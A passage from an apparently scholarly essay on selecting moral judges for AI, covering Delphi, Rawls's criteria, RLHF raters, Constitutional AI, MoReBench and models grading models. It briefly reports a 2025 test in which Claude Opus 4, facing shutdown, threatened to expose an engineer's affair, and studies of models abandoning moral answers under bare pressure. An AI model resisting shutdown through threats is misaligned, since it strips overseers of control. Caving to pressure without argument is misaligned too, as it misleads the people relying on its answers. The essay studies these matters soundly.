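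Rating the real-conflicts condition "partly met" is fairly generous. The Norm Bank includes the statement that it's wrong to name pets based on their appearance, and Delphi's answer is "No, it's normal". No two people's interests conflict there, so Rawls would not have used the verdict. Regina Rini, a philosopher who joined the project and coauthored the 2025 paper, had pointed out years earlier that Rawls's conditions exclude hypothetical cases.

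The last row of the table raises a different problem. Jiang and colleagues describe their approach as bottom-up, meaning that the model learns from examples rather than from principles it is given. But about 87% of the items derive from Social Chemistry, where annotators wrote rules. Rawls allowed judges to rely on modest, common-sense rules like "it is rude to interrupt." Still, he meant verdicts on cases to test the principles, and an annotator who starts with a rule may never have tried it on a case. In Moral Stories, the annotators knew the verdict before they had a case, because their task was to invent an immoral act.

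### Predicting judgments and giving them

Jiang and colleagues have a good answer to much of this. They set out to describe what people think, and they release the Norm Bank "without necessarily endorsing the correctness" of its judgments. Someone who wants to predict what American crowdworkers will say should keep their hasty and prejudiced judgments, because removing them would make the predictions less accurate. Describing what people think does require a sample that represents the population. The annotators don't represent Americans very well, but the researchers acknowledge this and call for broader data.

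They also prefer examples to rules for two reasons. Abstract principles are hard for software to apply when they conflict in a particular case, as when a lie would spare a loved one's feelings. Researchers who choose principles must also rely heavily on their own values, and a large collection of other people's views reduces the influence of those values without removing it.

On whether crowds are reliable, they cite work in which cognitive scientists used people's verdicts to find regular patterns in moral judgment, and an article by the philosopher Joshua Knobe arguing that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. They also cite Stephen Stich and Edouard Machery, who replied to Knobe that intuitions do differ between groups. If Knobe is right, a crowd of white American graduates may be a better guide to other people's judgments than one would expect. That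 would support Delphi as a description of people's moral judgments, but it would not show that those judgments are correct, because an error that most people share is also stable across groups.

The descriptive defence fits poorly with the appeal to Rawls, because a survey of moral opinion doesn't need his authority, and he filtered verdicts in the hope of finding principles that reasonable people would accept. It also fits poorly with how people have used Delphi, since its predictions of what annotators would condemn have determined what other software does. Jiang and colleagues report that researchers, some of them from the Delphi team, have used the model to steer software away from harmful acts in a text-based game and to make chatbots safer. Jiang and colleagues themselves also use it to choose the more morally positive sentences for computer-written stories.

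Talat and colleagues make a stronger form of this objection, arguing that any system that outputs moral judgments is normative, whatever its makers intend, because a moral judgment is a claim about how things ought to be. That goes slightly too far. "Most of our annotators would call this rude" is a prediction about people, and it can be true even if the act isn't rude. But Delphi's output was only "It's rude", which a visitor to the website could easily take as a verdict.

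Their other main objection is to averaging. When hundreds of people at a fair guessed the weight of an ox, the average came very close, but the ox had a weight that somebody could check. They point out that training on labels can at best reproduce the answers one would get by polling the same population at the same time. The case of the second town and the hill people has a close real parallel. In parts of Europe, most people hold hostile views of Roma, and a model trained on labels from those places could learn to approve of discriminating against them.

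Talat and colleagues see the remedy as public argument, through which societies came to condemn slavery and to accept gay people. A model that only gives answers leaves people no way to contest them. Rawls's procedure does better here than Delphi because it produces plainly worded principles that people can discuss openly. Delphi's website let users mark an answer as wrong and explain why, but Delphi gave no reasons for them to dispute.

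They are less convincing when they treat diversity among annotators as a flaw. They argue that conflicting verdicts can't all guide a single moral system, so a model built from those verdicts would contradict itself. But a researcher can use disagreement to find the cases that need more thought, as Rawls did when he asked what principles would imply for questions that still divided people.

### Potatoes, presents and human rights

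Visitors to the website found Delphi's weaknesses within days. Colin Allen and Brett Karlan of the University of Pittsburgh collected some of them in an article for the Carnegie Council. Delphi labeled it immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed one's children. It labeled spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for them okay, but spending $15 billion wasteful. Other answers were racist or sexist, or approved of genocide. Delphi's researchers added a disclaimer, then a set of terms that users had to accept, and an update removed some of the worst answers.

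The preprint had already listed some of Delphi's failures. Delphi labeled running a blender rude at 3 p.m. as well as at 3 a.m., and labeled stealing money if you are bored okay. Talat and colleagues noticed that some of Delphi's verdicts aren't about morality. Its answer on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is true of the drinker's health but is no reason to blame anyone.

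To test for prejudice more systematically, Jiang and colleagues used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They wrote 38 statements based on it and combined each with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 sentences, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has every right in the declaration, so they counted any output from Delphi that disagreed as an error. This is a better test than the 92.8% figure because the standard comes from outside the labels.

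Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements. The rate was 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people, and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation. When Jiang and colleagues changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. They read this as a sign that Delphi has learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. Another explanation is that "poor people have the right to own property" can also be read as a claim about what rights people actually have, which is false in some places. The remaining disagreements involved, among others, homeless people and people from North Korea, and Jiang and colleagues think they probably come from deep-seated biases in the data.

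Delphi also fails outside the culture of its annotators. It treats eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive.

### Two corrections from above

By 2025, the researchers had come to argue that a model learning from examples needs correction from principles. They said Rawls had made the same change in 1971, when he saw that bottom-up methods can absorb widespread prejudice and amended his method so that theory and common opinion could correct each other. Their description of reflective equilibrium is right, but the procedure in Rawls's 1951 article already screened the judges and their judgments and let a well-tested principle overturn a considered judgment. Delphi had neither safeguard, so it lacked more of the early procedure than the 2025 paper's history suggests.

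For the first correction, the researchers took 78,131 questions that people had asked on the website, most of them about gender, race, religion or other aspects of identity. At least three crowdworkers saw each question with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. The researchers added the results to the Norm Bank and trained a new model, Delphi+.

| Wording of the human-rights statements | Delphi's errors | Delphi+'s errors |
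|---|---|---|
| "have the right" | 1.3% (about 105 statements) | 0.7% (about 57) |
| "should have the right" | 0.2% (about 16) | 0.1% (about 8) |

Errors roughly halved, although Jiang and colleagues used no principle to overrule anybody. They concede that the approach is still driven by data, but call it an approximation of a top-down measure because they chose which gaps to fill. The improvement suggests that crowdworkers held better views on these subjects than Delphi had learned from the Norm Bank, which had too few examples. If so, much of what looked like the annotators' prejudice was due to a lack of data. But the workers saw Delphi's answer first, and some may have let a bad one stand, since assessments attributed to an AI swayed people in the kidney experiments.

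The second correction, Delphi-Hybrid, uses explicit rules. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", the system makes paraphrases and splits the sentence into "shooting a bear" and "save your child". It collects Delphi's verdict on every version and part. It then adds verdicts from hand-written rules based on ten principles, such as "do not kill", and marks every pair of verdicts that conflict. To decide which verdicts to keep, it maximises

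Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps verdict i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is that verdict's weight. The second sum runs over the conflicting pairs, and xᵢⱼ is 1 unless the system keeps both verdicts in the pair. Keeping a verdict therefore adds its weight to the total and subtracts one point for each conflicting verdict that the system also keeps. The system then takes the majority among the remaining verdicts as its final answer.

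Delphi's verdicts on the whole situation and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, while its verdicts on the parts and the verdicts from the rules have a weight of 1. Dropping one of Delphi's main verdicts is worthwhile only if it conflicts with at least four other kept verdicts, but a rule's verdict can be dropped if it conflicts with two. The principles therefore have only a small influence on the result. Rawls's fourth test, by contrast, depends on whether the judges themselves come to side with the principle.

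Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult and morally charged questions from the website, and 2.0% less accurate on a sample from the Norm Bank. Unlike Delphi alone, it also lets a reader trace which verdicts led to an answer. But the correct answers in both tests came from crowdworkers, with a majority of five deciding the website questions. If a rule corrected a prejudice that most of them shared, the test would count the correction as an error, so the 2.0% drop might include a few improvements that can't be identified from these scores.

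The ten principles come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who aimed to describe the moral system that "most thoughtful people" use implicitly. Jiang and colleagues say they don't endorse Gert's theory and that other rules would also work. But Gert's thoughtful people are rather like Rawls's competent judges, so a filter on judges did enter the project through the rules that correct the labels.

### What changed after the criticism

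In the Carnegie Council article, Allen and Karlan mainly criticized the preprint's scholarship. The preprint had called it "arbitrary and simplistic" to apply ethical theories to real situations and had preferred a bottom-up approach, without mentioning two decades of work on combining bottom-up and top-down methods. Allen had cowritten a well-known book on the subject. The 2025 paper cites that book and adopts its view that machines need both methods. Rini and Sydney Levine are coauthors of the paper and contributed expertise in moral psychology. The paper calls the annotators a limited slice of the population, whereas the preprint had presented their judgments as diverse. It also says that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions.

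The reply to Talat and colleagues is less satisfactory. The 2025 paper cites them for the view that morality is too personal and contested to build into a machine, and answers with evidence that societies agree on a good deal, such as the prohibition of homicide. That evidence doesn't answer their other argument, that an average has no moral authority even where people largely agree, as with hostility to Roma.

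### Which failures better judges would have prevented

The researchers never trained a version of Delphi on labels from people who met Rawls's conditions, so we can only infer how it would have behaved. Many of Delphi's most embarrassing failures probably had little to do with the annotators. Hardly any of them can have believed that boredom excuses theft or that violence to potatoes is immoral. Delphi had learned verdicts on similar phrases and extended them badly, and it would have had much the same problem if perfectly wise annotators had labelled the same phrases. More examples and better models are the obvious remedy. Rawls's demand for a short list of principles might also have helped, because a person who applies "do not steal" doesn't need a separate example to know that boredom is no excuse.

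Rawls's conditions do address other failures. Limiting the data to conflicts of interest would have excluded advice about allergies, so Delphi would probably not have learned to mix health with blame. Judges who had to inquire into the facts would have asked when the blender was running. If somebody had recorded the answers, the model could have learned from them that the time matters.

Rawls's condition that judges in different places agree would have exposed the mistake about eating in India if some of the judges had been Indian, but it would not have corrected the mistake. American and Indian judges would have disagreed, so the case would have dropped out, and Delphi would have had to guess from cases about eating in general. Judges who knew the custom could have given the right answer, so Rawls's knowledge requirement is more useful here than his agreement condition.

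The remaining errors about homeless people are the hardest to assess. If they come from a prejudice among annotators, calm and disinterested judges from the same population might well share it. An inquiry at which homeless people could speak, or a real test of the judges' sympathy, would be more likely to change some verdicts. The researchers could try a small, inexpensive version of such an inquiry by asking people who have been homeless to explain the relevant cases to a random half of the annotators and comparing the two halves' labels.

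## Choosing moral judges for large language models, 2022–2026

Delphi's developers set out to collect moral verdicts. The companies behind general chatbots mostly collect vaguer opinions about which of several answers is better. Many of those answers touch on right and wrong, so the people who rank them help decide what a chatbot will tell a landlady who asks whether she may turn away a couple from the hills.

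### Contractors who agreed with the researchers

OpenAI described the method in detail in 2022, when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. For some prompts the contractors wrote a good answer themselves. For others they ranked between four and nine answers that models had written. The researchers then trained a second network, called a reward model, to give every answer a score r. It estimates the chance that a contractor would prefer answer A to answer B as

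P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

so an answer that scores two points more than its rival should win 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the contractors' rankings as well as possible. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The formula has the same form as the one the kidney researchers used, but here the network works out the score from the text, without a list of features.

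To rank model outputs, Ouyang and colleagues looked for contractors who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. These criteria are close to Rawls's requirement that judges be sympathetic. But the researchers chose contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own answers on a practice task, whereas Rawls refused to identify good judges by their verdicts. If the researchers saw nothing wrong with an act, their test could turn away an applicant who did.

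This kind of screening was common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of training on human feedback, lists agreement with other raters and agreement with experts as standard criteria for keeping raters. OpenAI's screened contractors nevertheless agreed with one another less often (72.6% of the time) than a group from the same suppliers who had taken no screening test (77.3%). Most of the prompts were ordinary requests for writing, ideas or information, so neither figure measures moral agreement.

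Ouyang and colleagues write that the model learned the preferences of three groups. The first was the contractors, who mostly lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. The second was the researchers themselves, who wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases. The third was OpenAI's customers, whose prompts supplied most of the data and who came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees. The model hedged too much, even on questions with a fairly clear answer, and the researchers suspect that this was partly because they had instructed contractors to reward admissions of uncertainty.

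To save money, the researchers had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each, so they couldn't tell from the data where contractors would have disagreed, or whether the same few people kept dissenting on the same subject. They suggest giving more weight to members of a minority when a text particularly affects that minority. This would help the hill couple only if the company had hired somebody from the hills.

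### Preferences as considered judgments

Brophy proposes treating raters' preferences as considered judgments. On this account, the internet text from which a model first learns corresponds to people's unexamined moral reactions, which are hasty and prejudiced. The raters' preferences correspond to the judgments left after these reactions are filtered, and the behaviour that training produces corresponds to principles. If the comparison holds, companies have unintentionally been using something like Rawls's method, and philosophers can tell them which steps they have left out.

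The comparison depends on whether a paid rater meets the conditions for a considered judgment. The table applies Rawls's shorter list of conditions, from 1971, to OpenAI's 2022 contractors. Brophy does not do this, so the assessments are inferences from OpenAI's description of the contractors' work.

| Rawls's condition | OpenAI's contractors |
|---|---|
| Calm | Probably met, although the work included reading violent and abusive text. |
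| Nothing to gain | Partly met. They had no stake in the user's problem, but they worked for the people who had written the instructions. |
| Confident | Mostly ignored. They could skip a very unclear prompt, but a ranking does not record doubt. |
| Able and in a position to decide correctly | Partly met. They had passed a screening test, but they saw only the text and not the situation behind it. |
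| Wanting to decide correctly | Probably met, but they were deciding a different question. |

The last row is the most serious problem. During training, the researchers put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. Suppose a landlady asks for a letter refusing the hill couple, and a contractor ranks a clear, polite draft above a clumsy one. The contractor has judged the letters, but may still think the refusal disgraceful. Even if the contractor were calmer or better informed, the ranking would not be a considered judgment about the refusal, because it is not a moral judgment. Brophy's comparison fits better when a company asks raters directly whether an answer is harmful or unfair.

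Brophy concedes a good deal of this. He says preferences still need filtering for quality, consistency and bias. He also grants that companies want acceptable behaviour, sometimes mainly to avoid a scandal, while reflective equilibrium aims at justified belief. He accepts, too, that the designers do any real reflecting. Given these concessions, his proposal is more convincing as advice to companies than as a description of what they do.

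He argues that good answers in ordinary use are not enough. His main evidence is a test that Anthropic disclosed in May 2025. In a simulation, its model Claude Opus 4 faced shutdown and threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair. The test shows that a model can behave well in ordinary conditions and badly under pressure, but not that revising principles and judgments together would have prevented the threat.

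### Written principles and models that grade

Having people rank answers is slow and expensive, so developers use models for some of the ranking. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, as Brophy describes it, a separate critic model compares answers using a written list of principles, and the main model is trained on the critic's preferences. Anthropic took the principles from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the published AI principles of other technology companies. The moral judges are then the people who chose the principles and the model that applies them to each case.

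The public can read a written list of principles and object to it, which is one clear advantage over a set of rankings. Rawls wanted principles in ordinary language for the same reason. A principle against refusing people a room because of where they come from could also override the judgments of a whole town of raters, but only if the critic applies it to the hill couple. As we saw, the town's residents may accept such a rule and deny that it was meant for hill people, and a critic trained on their writing might also exclude them.

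Brophy's scheme includes the constitution both among the principles and among the background theories that are supposed to test them. Daniels would object, because he required background theories to have independent support. If a developer's constitution guides the critic, and the critic's preferences then count as considered judgments, their agreement with the constitution is not independent evidence for it.

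Outsiders can check these things only where a company publishes its methods. Brophy left out Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because its alignment work was less rigorous or less open. Brophy also described the leading laboratories' use of several newer training methods as limited or undisclosed.

### Philosophers write the marking scheme

Experts can also assess a model's reasoning rather than its verdict. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds of whom had doctorates. The experts wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal as a kindness, and the user asks whether to eat it anyway. In another, an AI research agent could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each criterion has a weight from −3,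 for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something essential.

MoReBench avoids a difficulty with MedEthEx, the hospital program that learned from an ethicist's answers. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) points out that MedEthEx needs one definite answer for each case. So it can't learn from two ethicists who disagree, and ends up approximating whichever one trained it. The MoReBench experts didn't need to agree on an answer. As a check, two groups of experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions about the same 30 dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that chance could easily explain.

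A drawback of this neutrality is that a skilful defence of the landlady that mentions the couple's interests before setting them aside could score as well as a criticism of her. However, the benchmark would not include her case, because the team removed scenarios containing discrimination or bias.

The experts' agreement sounds high. Chiu and colleagues report a value of 0.75 for Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance:

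κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

If two markers would agree half the time by luck, a chance-corrected score of 0.75 means they agreed 87.5% of the time. But these experts were deciding whether a model's answer met criteria that one expert had already written and another had reviewed. Their agreement shows that the criteria are clear enough to mark with, but not that two philosophers working separately would think the same things mattered.

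The team used GPT-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to do the marking for the main results. It matched the experts' marking nearly as well as the best alternative (F1 scores of 76.3 and 77.5) and cost $1.91 instead of $156.12. The models under test met about four fifths of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those on weighing considerations against each other.

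In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think these results make models look worse than they are. An essay on a dilemma doesn't have to mention everything relevant, so they asked models to list criteria, as the philosophers had done. The table shows how much of the philosophers' lists each model covered in its own list and in an ordinary answer.

| Model | Covered in an ordinary answer | Covered in a list of criteria |
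|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B (small) | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B (small) | 54.1% | 85.7% |

This is good evidence that models can identify the kinds of things that matter in a dilemma, but weaker evidence that they judge well. The two small models wrote much worse answers than the large ones, yet their lists were about as complete. A long list of sensible generalities will overlap with most of what anyone writes.

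Zhu and Lazar then checked the philosophers' criteria against the benchmark's own instructions, under which a criterion should describe what most good answers would contain and not depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 reviewed 11,450 criteria and proposed rewrites, which a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted or replaced. The two models changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

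Some of the original criteria were probably too demanding. Zhu and Lazar show that many combined two requirements in one or insisted on a particular way of making a point. But more general criteria are easier for both good and bad answers to meet. Under the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the test barely distinguished them. GPT-5.4 had also helped write the criteria that raised its own score.

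Eleven models also listed 5,748 points that the philosophers had missed, while the philosophers listed 2,542 that the models had missed, in 100 dilemmas that Zhu and Lazar selected because the philosophers seemed to have most to add there. About 59% of the models' extra points concern practical framing or admitting uncertainty, such as presenting a dilemma in a balanced way. Without these two categories, the totals are much closer, at 2,360 and 1,715. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some advice about how to reason may not count as a moral consideration. Such advice may also result from training, given that OpenAI was already telling contractors to reward admissions of uncertainty in 2022.

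### Advice that people rate above an ethicist's

Without an answer key, a developer might ask people to rate a model's advice. Danica Dillion and colleagues did this with The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports that 900 people recruited online rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, the comparison covered 50 dilemmas, and nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly.

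Readers with more training showed a weaker preference for GPT-4's ethical advice than the public did. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared Appiah's replies with GPT-4's without telling readers which was which. Members of the public chose GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time, business students 51.3%, and a panel of academics and clergy 55.5%. Only the public's preference was statistically significant. Just 11 of the experts took part in this comparison, so it could have missed a real preference among them.

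Style explains some of these results, though it is hard to say how much. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral explanations without knowing who had written them. The participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher than those by university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to GPT-4's writing style. Meincke and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. People who rated single pieces of advice then found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful.

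A second experiment by the same team shows how much ratings can depend on factors unrelated to whether advice is right. Among people who had seen no advice, 72.6% wanted it from a human expert. Among people who read both pieces of advice and knew their sources, 53.2% preferred the human's, compared with 46.3% when the researchers hid the sources.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that it was wrongheaded to trust the average opinion of casual raters over an answer Appiah had thought about for a long time. Appiah might still be wrong. But a rating records how advice strikes the reader. Ratings carry some information about quality, because a reader can notice when a reply ignores an important fact or contradicts itself. However, nearly everyone in the second town would think a columnist wise for gracefully defending the landlady and naive for criticising her.

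Another reason for caution is that training on human feedback pushes a language model towards answers that raters like, so high ratings are evidence that the training worked. Raters who share a mistake will reward advice that contains it, and then rate the resulting model as an expert.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Machidon and colleagues found that strong models match people's majority verdicts far better than they match people's reasons. One of their examples shows why the reasons matter. Someone asks a driver, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." All the people and all the models rejected the excuse, but every model marked it as morally wrong, while two of the three people marked it as irrelevant, presumably because stealing a car has nothing to do with whether the driver owes the toll.

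The same difference appeared across all the cases about excuses. People most often chose the reason that the excuse was irrelevant (37.9% of their choices), while the three strongest models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. A label records only that the excuse fails, not why. Someone who thinks the theft is irrelevant should also reject "No because I borrowed this car", but someone who is reacting to the theft might not. In Rawls's terms, two different sets of principles can fit the same considered judgments and still give different answers in the next case.

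Machidon and colleagues stress that the reasons a model states may not be the ones that produced its verdict. They also had only five annotators, of broadly Central European background, so another group might have given different reasons.

Most tests of models would not detect the difference. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence and found that 52 compared verdicts with a reference answer, such as crowdworkers' labels or an expert's opinion. Only ten tested whether a verdict fell within the range that reasonable people could accept.

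Baum and Slavkovik argue that combining different people's verdicts, which is social aggregation, can't replace weighing the morally relevant facts of a case against one another, which is moral aggregation. Their example is a program that must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph. The picture shows a naked child, documents the horror of war, has great historical importance, and depicts a woman who is still alive. In their view, somebody still weighs these facts to reach a verdict, but a developer who collects only verdicts can't see how.

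In a hypothetical case, three raters agree that the post should come down if it would seriously distress young users and the history it records is easy to find elsewhere. The first rater believes both conditions are met, the second believes only that the post would cause distress, and the third believes only that the history is easy to find. Two of the three therefore vote to leave the post up. But two also believe that it would cause distress, two believe that the history is easy to find, and all three accept that the post should come down if both are true. A developer would keep the post by counting verdicts but remove it by counting opinions on the reasons. The developer can't tell from the raters' answers which way of counting is right.

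### A judge without fatigue or a stake

Models already grade other models, which raises the question of whether one could count as a competent judge. A current model meets some of Rawls's requirements better than most people do. It can read the whole story without getting tired, has no room to rent out and so no stake in the case, and has far more knowledge of the world than the average intelligent person. It has also learned from a huge amount of writing in which people describe what they want and why, which is a large part of what Rawls meant by sympathy. A model that has learned from the writing of hill people as well as townspeople could at least explain the couple's side to raters who have never heard it.

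Rawls also required reasonableness, including the ability to find what matters in a case and to change one's mind for good reasons. The evidence that models have these abilities is mixed, and much of it comes from models that newer ones have surpassed. Kilov and colleagues first used 12 short stories from earlier research that already singled out the morally important facts. They had 590 people compare the answers of six models with the best answers from a group of non-philosophers. Four of the models identified what mattered better than those answers did, and none did worse. The researchers then wrote new stories that buried the important facts among irrelevant ones, as a real message might, and several models did significantly worse than people.

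Irrelevant details can also change a model's verdict. Zhu and Lazar, who are generally optimistic about models, cite work from 2026 in which incidental emotional content shifted moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* describes a 2025 study by Vanessa Cheung and colleagues in which models showed some human biases more strongly than people do. Rewording a yes-or-no question could reverse a model's decision. This alone would not disqualify a model, since philosophers' verdicts also shift with wording, but it removes one reason for preferring a model to a person.

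*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* also tested how nine models responded to bare pressure, such as a statement that experts or most people favour a certain answer. On factual questions, the models switched from a wrong answer to a right one more often (40.2%) than from a right one to a wrong one (31.8%). On moral questions from ETHICS, the two rates were almost equal, at 36.8% and 37.1%. The researchers conclude that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad.

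That conclusion goes beyond the data. Before any pressure, the models matched the moral labels only 50.3% of the time, which is about chance, although other researchers have found much closer matches with questions from the same source. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the labels, pressure towards a label and pressure away from it should change those answers equally often, regardless of the model's ability. The experiment does show that many models give up a moral answer even when they receive no argument against it. GPT-4o did so in roughly one case in seven, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so in nearly two thirds of cases.

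A judge must also be consistent, since Rawls's stability condition excludes one who decides like cases differently. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small models to reason as followers of one ethical theory about three versions of the same situation. They translated the answers into logical statements and checked each pair for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the theory and the situation. The versions raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the changes in the answers may have been reasonable, and results from small models are a poor guide to how the largest ones would do. The findings are still a good reason to test a model this way before using it as a judge.

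Better models may well overcome all these weaknesses, but a calm, attentive and consistent model could still be wrong in the way its teachers were. *A moral Turing test* (2026), for example, tested two early OpenAI models on a set of dilemmas that included the runaway trolley and the footbridge. The models reproduced the human pattern, in which people accept a sacrifice more readily when it is impersonal than when someone has to push the victim. Singer traces people's horror of pushing to evolution, but a language model has no evolutionary history, so it presumably learned the reaction from people.

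The same goes for personal stakes. A model gains nothing if the hill couple find nowhere to live. But if it learned about housing mainly from the second town's residents, who wanted the rooms for themselves, it will repeat their conclusions without sharing their motive. It would pass Rawls's test because it has no stake of its own, but the residents' interests would still distort its judgments.

Consulting several models doesn't help much either. In Machidon and colleagues' study, the three strongest models, each from a different company, gave the same verdict 91.2% of the time, compared with 88.1% for people. Their reasons for calling ordinary acts wrong overlapped much more than people's did, at 0.69 against 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Condorcet's theorem applies only if judges make their mistakes independently. Models trained on much the same text probably don't, so a unanimous panel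 of five would add little to the opinion of one, even though it would look like very strong agreement.
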